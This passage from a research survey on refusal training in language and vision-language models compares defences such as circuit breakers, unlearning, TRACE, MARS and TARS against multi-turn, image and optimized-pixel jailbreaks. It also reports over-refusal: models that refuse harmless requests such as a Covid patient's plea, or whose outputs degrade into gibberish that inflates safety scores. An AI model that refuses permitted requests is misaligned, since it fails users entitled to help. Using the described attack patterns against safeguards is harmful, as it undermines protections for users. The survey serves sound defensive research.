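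Training on multi-turn data did not make circuit breakers effective on every model. On a version of Llama-8B trained to reason at length before answering, they lowered ActorAttack's ASR only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while SFT lowered it to 44.5% and X-Boundary to 34.0%. They also barely reduced compliance with plain HarmBench requests, from 55.4% to 52.8%. The training therefore failed on plain requests too, a possibility that has to be ruled out before a high multi-turn ASR can be attributed to poor transfer.

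### Transfer from single-turn text training

In the most recent comparison, *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) again trained without conversations. They trained several models with SFT, DPO and X-Boundary on the same 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. They then ran seven multi-turn attacks, including a replay of the human testers' conversations from 2024. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the seven attacks.

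| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | X-Boundary | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

Neither standard text training nor X-Boundary helped much, and on the largest of these models all three made the attacks more successful. The X-Boundary result is weak evidence about transfer, because the training had little effect on single-turn attacks either. On Llama-3.1, GCG's success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.8%, and AutoDAN's rose. Four hundred examples with the method's default settings may not have been enough.

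TRACE is a loss on text that gives more weight to some tokens of the safe answer than to others. It compares the original model with a copy whose refusal direction has been projected out of its weights. For each token $y_j$, the difference in log-probability shows how much the token depends on refusal, and a running sum passes part of that credit back to earlier tokens:

$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)-\log\pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j),\qquad G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}$$

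Suppose an answer has two tokens with differences of 0.6 and 1.0. At $\lambda=0.5$, the setting in the main results, their returns are 1.1 and 1.0, so the first token gets more weight even though its own difference is smaller. A second term makes the model less likely to produce selected tokens of the harmful answer or probable substitutes for them.

Adding only the weighting to DPO cut Llama-3.1's average multi-turn ASR from 58.9% to 41.3%. Single-turn text training can therefore transfer to conversations much better than it does with plain SFT or DPO. The refusal direction contributes to this transfer even though the loss acts on text. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the altered copy with the original model, which removes the information about refusal, TRACE's ASR rose from 27.1% to 42.1%.

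They also give a condition under which such transfer must occur. Let $Q(c)$ be the probability of an unsafe next token at some point $c$ in a conversation, and let $\bar c$ be a point in a training answer with the same harmful intent. Suppose training cuts $Q(\bar c)$ by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$, and that moving between the two points costs at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in each model. Then

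$$Q_{\text{new}}(c)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q_{\text{new}}(\bar c)\le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta}Q_{\text{base}}(\bar c)\le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}Q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

If training makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely and the history can change their probability by a factor of two, training still makes them at least 2.5 times less likely in the conversation. If the history can change their probability by a factor of more than about 3.2, the inequality no longer guarantees any improvement. The condition applies to either kind of loss. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that history substantially changes an answer's hidden states, which suggests that the factor could be large, but the attack results in *TRACE* don't measure it.

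The size of TRACE's advantage needs independent confirmation. Li, Li and colleagues explored its settings on Llama-3.1 using the same benchmarks they report, so those attacks were not fully held out. Some baseline figures also repeat across models, in what look like copying errors. The original Qwen-3.5-27B, left out of the table here, has the same seven multi-turn scores as the original Llama-3.1, and X-Boundary's score on the replayed human conversations is 56.48% for both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-9B.

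TRACE also made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1, refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, compared with 11.2% after SFT and 12.8% after X-Boundary. A milder setting lowered that rate to 12.2% but raised the multi-turn ASR to 31.3%, still about half the rate for the other methods.

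## From text training to images in vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so a user can show it something harmful without putting it into words. Developers usually build such a model by attaching an image encoder to a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text. Whether that refusal extends to harmful images depends on what the language model receives from the encoder.

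### How an image reaches the language model

A picture passes through an encoder, which turns it into vectors, and then a projector, which converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the computation as

$$y=\mathcal{L}_\sigma\big(e_T,\;\mathcal{P}_\psi(\mathcal{V}_\theta(x_I))\big)$$

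where $x_I$ is the picture, $\mathcal{V}_\theta$ the encoder, $\mathcal{P}_\psi$ the projector and $e_T$ the vectors for the words of the prompt. The language model $\mathcal{L}_\sigma$ reads both sets of vectors and writes the answer $y$.

The same language model answers prompts with and without pictures, so refusal training on text might also protect against harmful prompts that include pictures. But the projector can turn a picture into vectors that no word produces, which could lead to hidden states that never occurred during text training. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that hidden states for inputs with a picture clustered separately from those for text alone, even when the picture was blank or random noise.

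The tests use pictures in three ways:

- The picture illustrates a harmful request that the text already states.
- The picture carries the harm, as an object, a scene or written words, and the text looks innocent.
- An attacker optimizes the pixels to make the model comply.

### The LLaVA-NeXT experiment

Zou and colleagues applied representation rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. They froze the encoder and projector and trained adapters in layers 14 to 16 of the language model, with the loss at layer 16.

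Training alternated between text examples and examples with images, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from text alone. For the image examples, a LLaVA model described photographs from COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes. An uncensored language model then wrote harmful requests related to each description, along with harmful answers. The rerouting loss covered every token after the image. The retain set also included ordinary conversations about images.

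The test used 133 harmful text-image pairs, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from MM-SafetyBench, another safety benchmark. Zou and colleagues ran each pair unchanged and again with an image optimized to make the model begin its answer by complying. The optimization could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People labelled the replies. The table gives ASRs in percent, and the numbers of pairs are calculated from those percentages.

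| Category | Pairs | Original, no attack | Original, optimized image | Rerouted, no attack | Rerouted, optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 35 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 22.9 |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 45.5 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malware | 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Physical harm | 22 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Economic harm | 7 | 57.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
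| Fraud | 27 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Privacy violation | 15 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| **All** | **133** | **77.4** | **91.0** | **2.3** | **14.3** |

Without an attack, the rerouted model complied with three requests, all about illegal activity, while the original complied with 103. With optimized images, the counts rose to 19 and 121. A safety prompt was much easier to undo than rerouting. It cut the original model's attack success rate to 12.0% on the unaltered pairs, but optimized images raised the rate to 96.2%.

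General ability barely changed. The score on MMMU, a set of questions about images, fell from 34.7 to 34.2, and the score on LLaVA-Wild, a test of conversation about images, rose from 79.2 to 79.3. Zou and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests with images.

The result for optimized images comes from one attack, which was optimized only to produce a compliant opening, so an attack aimed at the whole answer might work better. Stronger attacks later showed that the original tests had overstated the text models' resistance to optimized input vectors. Optimizing an image is more restricted than optimizing those vectors directly, because the attacker can use only the vectors that the encoder and projector produce from permitted pixels.

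Like the main circuit-breaker experiment, this one had no SFT or DPO model for comparison. Repeating the training without the image examples would measure transfer from text.

### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a text-only test with a loss on outputs. They call the method textual unlearning, and it also trains only the language model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\ell(y^{-}\mid x)+\ell(y^{+}\mid x)+\text{KL}(\pi_{0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

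Here $\ell$ is the SFT loss and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The first term makes the harmful answer $y^{-}$ less likely, the second makes the refusal $y^{+}$ more likely, and the KL term keeps answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

They tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on two existing sets of attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs perturbed images with harmless-looking text, and JailBreakV combines several kinds of text and image attack. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, as judged by Llama Guard.

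| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV, LLaVA-1.5 | Jailbreak in Pieces, LLaVA-1.6 | JailBreakV, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| SFT, FigStep images | 61.1 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| SFT, JailBreakV images | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

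Text-only unlearning had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all four columns and took about 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 for training with images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of images, because the training sets also covered different harms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on FigStep, a small set of images that contain written harmful requests, barely reduced ASR. SFT on the more varied JailBreakV images reduced it almost as much as text unlearning did. None of the baselines used SFT on text alone.

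The Jailbreak in Pieces result is evidence that text training can transfer to images optimized in advance. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker optimized new images against the trained model, as Zou and colleagues did.

A later replication found that textual unlearning can severely damage a model. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which then replied safely to at least 95% of the prompts on three image benchmarks. But the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of written answers about images, fell from 29.8 to zero, and the paper describes its output as repetitive. The damage may have occurred because the loss doesn't limit how improbable the harmful answers can become. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported almost no change in visual question answering, but that test requires only very short answers and could miss such a failure. Some of the low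 attack success rates from unlearning may therefore come from models that had stopped writing useful text.

### When the text already reveals the harm

SFT and DPO on text produced similar safety scores with much less damage. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone or on text with images, then measured the percentage of safe replies on three image benchmarks.

| Training | JailBreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe |
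|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1 | 50.6 | 25.3 |
| SFT, text only | 95.8 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| DPO, text only | 90.1 | 90.6 | 98.0 |
| SFT, text and images | 81.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| DPO, text and images | 97.1 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

Text-only SFT matched training with images because, they argue, the models could recognize the harm without looking at the picture. In one example, the picture shows gambling and the text asks about an online gambling site. They call this visual safety information leakage, and define it as a case in which a safety judge $J$ reaches the same verdict on the text $T$ alone as on the text with its image $I$:

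$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

To measure leakage, they ran Llama Guard on four benchmarks. On VLSafe, it flagged 91.4% of the image-text pairs as harmful, and 91.1% from the text alone. The difference was under one percentage point on every benchmark. A judge that largely ignored the images would also produce such small differences, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the printed examples do show harm stated in the text.

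These results show that text training transfers when a picture only illustrates a harmful request. This is an easy kind of transfer because the model sees a familiar harmful prompt with extra vectors attached. Leakage may also affect the LLaVA-NeXT experiment. On HarmBench's image set, which supplied 54 of the 133 pairs, Llama Guard flagged 30.9% of pairs with the image and 30.0% from the text as well.

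Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs whose text reveals nothing harmful. On this test, models trained only on text did worse than those trained with images.

### When only the image shows the harm

Ordinary refusal training on text hardly transfers to harmful pictures. For *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, gore, pornography and other sensitive subjects, and had a model write a caption for each. They asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the caption or the picture. Averaged over seven subjects, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply for 74.6% of the captions but only 4.6% of the pictures. For LLaVA-1.6, the rates were 33.0% and 0.9%.

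The gap is large, but refusal isn't always the right response, since the pictures include alcohol and cigarettes and describing a cigarette does no obvious harm. *Text2VLM* (2025) found a gap in the same direction, especially for medical safety, after converting text prompts into prompts with images. The models it tested were also poor at refusing many of the harmful text prompts, so weak training on text explains part of the problem.

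Further training on text can help when the picture contains a written request. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on text with SFT on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images. Both were tested on FigStep and on MSSBench, which pairs one harmless instruction with different pictures, so that following it is safe in one setting and dangerous in another. The model should help in the safe setting and warn about the danger in the other. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, text SFT and image SFT.

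| Model | FigStep ASR | MSSBench, correct when unsafe | MSSBench, correct when safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 3.3 / 10.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 / 95.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.5 / 18.8 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 3.8 / 62.1 | 99.2 / 99.6 / 64.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8 / 30.6 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 1.0 / 60.3 | 99.7 / 99.3 / 63.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on text nearly eliminated LLaVA's harmful replies to FigStep but had little effect on InternVL's. Qwen's starting attack success rate of 58.53% is identical to its score on an unrelated test of ability, which may be due to a copying error.

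On MSSBench, text SFT made almost no difference. Image SFT appeared to help Qwen and InternVL, but both models also gave many wrong answers in safe settings. They had mostly learned to refuse when a picture was present. When Ding and colleagues replaced the picture with a plain white image, the two models refused 42% and 49% of safe instructions.

When the image training answers were rewritten to begin by explaining the danger, accuracy in safe settings improved to 91.2% for Qwen and 88.3% for InternVL. Accuracy in unsafe settings fell to 23.0% and 35.4%, still well above text SFT. As with requests disguised as code, changing the content of the training answers made a large difference without a hidden-state loss.

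#### New styles of written image

Refusal can fail to transfer even to written requests when their appearance changes. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning loss to three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS feeds image information into the language model at many layers.

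After training on text, all three models had an attack success rate below 0.5% on 500 FigStep images, as scored by Llama Guard. The researchers then made 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, on topics the unlearning had targeted.

| Model | Harmful replies by Llama Guard (%) | Replies without a refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.3 | 69.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 19.2 | 57.7 |
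| IDEFICS | 39.4 | 64.4 |

Neither column reliably estimates the true rate. The phrase search counts gibberish as a success, while Llama Guard missed 74% of the unlearned models' replies that human reviewers judged unsafe. Balaji and colleagues didn't report results on these images before unlearning, so their results don't show how much protection the training added. The results do show that a model can score near-perfectly on FigStep and still fail on many similar images.

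Balaji and colleagues also compared the hidden states before and after training, using a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. For harmful images in LLaVA, the score was 0.95, although the share of FigStep replies without a refusal phrase had fallen from 86% to 1%. They conclude that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing near the output but did not much change how the model represented the images. The effect of a text loss can therefore transfer to images with little change to their hidden states. In the other two models, stronger transfer came with larger changes, but both models still often failed to refuse the new images.

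Balaji and colleagues reduced the share of replies to the new images that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe to zero by training only the parts of the language model most closely linked to behaviour on images. They used a small set of images to choose those parts, but did not train on the images. LLaVA still gave no refusal phrase in 47.1% of its replies, so some of the improvement may have come from nonsensical replies.

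### How an image shifts the hidden state

One explanation for these failures is that adding an image moves the hidden state out of the region where text refusal works. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) fitted a boundary between the hidden states of safe and unsafe text, then applied it to requests with images. About 95% of the safe requests fell on the safe side, but so did about 70% of the unsafe ones.

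*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the part of this movement that matters for safety by projecting it onto the refusal direction $v$, computed from text:

$$\Delta=\big(h(\text{text with image})-h(\text{text})\big)^\top v$$

In the earlier two-number example, where $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the cutoff is 2.3, suppose that adding a picture moves the harmful English request from (4, 2.5) to (1, 1.5). Its score falls from 4.4 to 1.8, so $\Delta$ is −2.6. The new score is below the cutoff, so the model answers even though the text is the same.

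The size and direction of the shift vary between studies. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the text refusal direction with the shift caused by adding a harmless image. It found that the two shared part of their geometry across models, and concluded that methods developed for text should transfer partially. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites one report that the refusal signal collapses in the middle layers when text and image conflict, and another that safety neurons respond unevenly across text and images.

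D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found the opposite shift in Gemma 3, towards refusal. Hidden states for both harmful and harmless images pointed strongly in that direction, although the model refused only 18.2% of the harmful images. The models differ from those in the earlier work, as does the task, which was image captioning. But the result also shows that a projection onto a refusal direction can reflect the presence of an image more than any tendency to refuse.

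### Bringing image states closer to text

If the shift prevents a refusal mechanism that already works on text from detecting harm, aligning image and text inputs should restore some refusals. Xu and colleagues first tested this by adding the average hidden state of a caption to the hidden states of the matching picture. This increased refusals, most of all when applied to the layers where refusal of text begins.

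They then developed text-guided alignment (TGA), which applies a hidden-state loss while a model learns to read images. For each picture, training uses a generated caption and a related text retrieved from a large collection. If $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ are the average hidden states of the picture, caption and retrieved text at layer $j$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}=\sum_j\Big(-\cos(I_j,C_j)+\log\big[1+e^{-(\cos(I_j,C_j)-\cos(R_j,C_j))}\big]\Big)$$

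The first term moves the image's representation closer to its caption's. The second term favours image representations that are closer to the caption's than the retrieved text's is. Like Bu and colleagues' consistency loss for languages, these terms align different forms of the same content so that existing refusals can apply to both.

TGA raised the average defence rate on harmful pictures to 21.2%, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model but different training data. The language model alone defended against 33.8% of the captions, so about 63% of its text defence carried over to images. TGA used no refusal training on images, but it was trained on ordinary images, and its collection of retrieved texts included 5,000 toxic ones. TGA also beat an unlearning baseline, which averaged 13.5%. Xu and colleagues describe that baseline as textual unlearning, but it has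 the same name as the version Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images, so the result doesn't show that TGA beats training on text alone.

D'Incà and colleagues corrected the shift without training. Their method, MARS, computes a refusal direction from text, then estimates the general effect of an image by averaging the hidden states of randomly coloured images. It subtracts that average from the hidden state of a new image. If the corrected state still points towards refusal, MARS adds more of the refusal direction while the model runs. The table gives the percentage of images each model refused to caption before and after MARS.

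| Model | Harmful images refused | Harmless images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 |

The harm was in the pictures, so this is much better evidence of a shared signal than a benchmark whose text reveals the harm. Some models needed the correction for the shift. Without it, Molmo2 refused 97.1% of harmful images and 99.2% of harmless ones. MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMMU from 50.8 to 38.2, although the other four models kept their scores.

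The same text direction also raised refusal on videos with harmful footage and a benign prompt. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. These results show that text and images share a usable refusal signal. Because MARS steers a model as it runs, they don't show whether training on text alone with a hidden-state loss would strengthen refusal of harmful images.

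## Refusal of harmless requests

Refusal training that transfers to new languages, disguises and kinds of harm can also make a model refuse harmless requests on similar subjects. Suppose a model's hidden states give each prompt a score, and the model refuses prompts that score above a cutoff. In the training data, harmful text scores above 4 and everyday text scores below 0, so any cutoff between 0 and 4 separates them perfectly. With a cutoff of 2, the model refuses a new kind of harmful request that scores 2.2, which counts as successful transfer, but it also refuses a harmless question about the side effects of an illegal drug, which scores 2.6. With a cutoff of 3, it answers both the harmful request and the harmless question.

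### The WildChat and OR-Bench tests

Zou and colleagues tested their circuit-breaker models on 500 English requests from WildChat that the dataset did not mark as toxic. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral (10 to 17 requests), which could be chance, and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 (11 to 31), which probably isn't. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, refused 20.6% of the same requests, which made the increases from circuit breakers look small.

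*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from Confirm Labs, describes an independent test with a very different result. Refusals by the released Llama-3 model rose from 4% to 38.5% on prompts from OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that sound harmful. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers describes rerunning the WildChat test on 200 requests and getting figures similar to Zou and colleagues'. The difference between the OR-Bench and WildChat results therefore comes mainly from the prompts, not from how each group counted refusals.

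WildChat samples whatever people ask a chatbot, and most of that is nowhere near a harmful subject. OR-Bench starts from harmful prompts, which a language model rewrites into harmless ones that still sound alarming. One example in *OR-Bench* (2024) asks for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered. If a share $q$ of a prompt set lies near harmful topics, the set's overall refusal rate is

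$$r=q\,r_{\text{near}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{far}}$$

Circuit breakers raised refusal by 34.5 percentage points on OR-Bench and by 4.0 on WildChat. Both figures could be right about the same model. If training raised refusal only on prompts close to harmful topics, and by the same amount in both datasets, the results would agree if such prompts made up about 12% of WildChat ($4.0/34.5$). Nobody has measured that share.

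OR-Bench's main set is also much easier than the hardest test available. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted the hidden states that its prompts produce in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They lay close to those of benign prompts, while those of a smaller "hard" set lay nearer the harmful ones. The plots show only two dimensions, and neither model is Llama-3. Still, the original Llama-3 answered 96% of the OR-Bench prompts in the Confirm Labs test, so rerouting evidently changed its behaviour on many requests that it had already treated as harmless.

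The choice of prompts also affects the refusal rates measured for other methods. One model using Zhang and colleagues' method for reducing over-refusal still refused 6.8% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, 27.9% in OR-Bench and 28.4% in FalseReject. Kasliwal and colleagues treat any model that refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts as unfit for deployment, however many harmful requests it blocks. The circuit-breaker Llama-3 would meet that standard on WildChat but not on OR-Bench.

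The Confirm Labs researchers suspected that the model had started to react to individual words. It refused a plea for help from someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused a user who only mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs and liked guns. But a commenter pointed out that the model correctly refused a euphemistic question about putting one's boss to sleep forever, as well as French translations of harmful requests. Word matching can't explain those refusals. These examples are all hand-picked, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

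Another commenter asked whether the extra refusals matter, since it is suspicious for a user to insist that a request is legal. That is a fair point about some of the odder prompts, but not about the one involving the man with Covid. The researchers replied that shifting the line between acceptable and unacceptable prompts is the easiest way to make a model harder to attack. Some of the 90% fall in Llama-3's ASR may therefore come from such a shift. The original experiment doesn't show how much, because it didn't compare models at equal refusal rates on borderline prompts. Zou and colleagues matched their probes to the circuit breakers on refusals, but they used WildChat rather than borderline prompts.

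### Contaminated tests and nonsense answers

Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the retain set when they trained their circuit-breaker models, so it can't be used to test how those models handle unseen borderline prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* measured the effect by retraining both models with the same code and settings but without XSTest. The retrained Llama-3 complied with slightly fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. Mistral complied with far fewer and answered many with gibberish, so its earlier compliance had depended on training on the test prompts.

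Gibberish creates a second problem, because a search for refusal phrases misses it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a release of answers from 26 models, counts a reply to a harmless prompt as an answer if it contains no refusal phrase, so a string of random words counts as help. Judges of harmful content count gibberish as safe, so a model that produced only gibberish would get perfect scores for both safety and helpfulness. A test of its general ability would expose the failure. The release includes the raw replies, so other researchers can score them again with a better judge.

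Zou and colleagues knew of this problem and added a perplexity check to the phrase search for their circuit-breaker models. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. For random words at 0.0001 each, it is 10,000, so a check that flags only high perplexity would catch them easily. The same check would miss repetition, because once a fragment has appeared several times, a language model might give each further token a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of about 1.1, which is lower than that of ordinary prose. Wertheizer and colleagues found that much of the garbled text from their retrained circuit breakers was repetitive in this way.

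A safety classifier can't detect needless refusals either, because a refusal of a harmless question contains nothing unsafe. As in the multilingual tests, counting useful answers, refusals and nonsense separately would help. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) does part of this by counting partial refusals as well as full ones. It found that many defences performed worst on benign prompts with sensitive wording.

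### How the retain set draws the boundary

When a new prompt resembles both harmful and retained text, how training shifts its hidden state depends on which training examples are nearest to it. Neither the rerouting loss nor the retain loss applies to the prompt directly, so the shift comes from weight changes learned on other examples.

In the earlier example, adding harmless questions that score between 2 and 3 to the retain set would rule out a cutoff of 2. The model would then answer the question about drug side effects, but it would also answer the new kind of harmful request, which scores 2.2. No cutoff handles both prompts correctly, so training has to separate them, which is the aim of X-Boundary's additional loss.

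After XSTest was removed, the harmless text in both retain sets was mainly ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Llama-3's retain set still contained refusals, and the model had already learned to distinguish questions that only sound harmful from those that are. Mistral had neither advantage, which probably explains why its refusals of harmless requests increased more.

In Zou and colleagues' ablation, removing those refusals from the retain data cut Llama-3's average ASR from 2.5% to 0.6% but hurt its general ability. The version without them looks about four times as safe if judged only by ASR, which doesn't measure general ability.

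The likely reason is that the circuit-breaker set includes harmful requests as well as harmful answers. A model that is about to refuse has just processed such a request, so without examples of refusals to preserve, rerouting can disrupt its state too. Attacks then fail more often because the model breaks down earlier. The MT-Bench score also fell, so the damage evidently spread to ordinary conversation. Zou and colleagues did not report refusals of harmless requests for this version, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

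Difficult harmless examples also help when they are used to train a detector instead of the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a detector to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. At first it fired on 78% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, apparently because it had learned to recognize that style. After training on examples of that kind, it fired on none of them, and the defence still cut the attack success rate on HarmBench requests from 93.5% to 5.5%.

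Training on text can lead to the same mistake. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models trained with SFT to ignore malicious instructions hidden in their input. Inserting certain trigger words made these models refuse harmless tasks much more often, while matched control words did not. The models also refused harmless tasks more often when the tasks came at the end of the prompt.

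### Safety plotted against compliance

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* trains each method several times with different amounts of harmful data and plots the results as a curve, because one safety score and one compliance score can't show whether a method is better or merely more cautious. The horizontal axis is the share of attacks the model resists, averaged over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and persuasion prompts. The vertical axis is compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts. A curve further up and to the right is better because the model is safer at the same level of compliance.

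The paper's own method, TARS, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. It starts from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, and first applies a light round of SFT so that the model reasons in writing before it answers. Reinforcement learning then uses 2,000 prompts. The share of harmful ones, $\lambda$, is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the rest are half ordinary instructions and half prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench. The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

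$$r=r_{\text{format}}\times\begin{cases}r_{\text{safety}} & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

The format reward is 1 if the answer has a properly marked reasoning section and 0 otherwise. A moderation tool sets the safety reward, and a model of human preferences sets the helpfulness reward.

A refusal earns the full safety reward of 1 on a harmful prompt. If it earns 0.2 on a harmless one, a model that refuses everything would average 0.92 when 90% of prompts are harmful, but only 0.28 when 10% are. Harmless prompts therefore penalize indiscriminate refusal, as a retain set does. A model trained on harmful prompts alone produced shorter reasoning and refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

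For the comparisons, SFT trained the model on eight reasoned answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. DPO used pairs of answers ranked by the reward, with an added SFT term. Another version used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. All started from Qwen and used the same prompts and roughly equal compute. The paper presents the results as plots, and the table describes each method's position in them.

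| Training | Position on the plot | Effect of more harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TARS | best combination of safety and compliance | safer, less compliant |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | behind TARS, ahead of SFT | safer, less compliant |
| SFT with reasoning | behind both forms of reinforcement learning | little change in safety |
| DPO with reasoning | behind TARS | little change in safety |
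| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | slightly behind TARS | one model only |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | low compliance, because of gibberish | one model only |

The methods' safety ranking depends somewhat on the attack. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG, but less safe under PAIR. With an even mix of prompts, TARS resisted 94.5% of the PAIR attacks in which it completed its reasoning, compared with 73.0% for SFT. Under GCG, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%, but GCG prevented TARS from completing its reasoning in nearly a third of cases.

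TARS computes its reward from text and has no hidden-state loss, so a good balance between safety and compliance doesn't require one. But the comparison with circuit breakers is less fair than the one with SFT. TARS was trained on OR-Bench prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, while the circuit breakers were retrained without XSTest or any similar replacement. The TARS paper's ablation shows that removing the OR-Bench prompts makes TARS refuse more. The starting models also differ, and there is no circuit-breaker version of the small Qwen model.

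TARS also separated harmless prompts from attacks more widely in the model's hidden states than the other training methods did, before the model had written any reasoning. On a two-dimensional map on Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page, the margin between XSTest's harmless prompts and GCG attacks was 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. But reinforcement learning without reasoning beat SFT on the main plot despite its smaller margin, so the margin is a poor guide to how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

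### Equal attack success, unequal usefulness

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, 900 are harmless but touch on harmful subjects, and 9,000 are ordinary. Two models each have an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, and each refuses 1% of ordinary requests. They differ only on the 900 harmless requests that touch on harmful subjects, of which model A refuses 4% and model B refuses 40%.

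| Outcome per day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 |
| Sensitive harmless requests refused | 36 | 360 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 90 | 90 |
| Share of all refusals that are correct | 43% | 17% |

Model B refuses 324 more people a day than the other model, and they are likely to include nurses asking about overdoses and parents asking about abuse. Neither a comparison of attack success rates nor a test on ordinary requests would show this difference.

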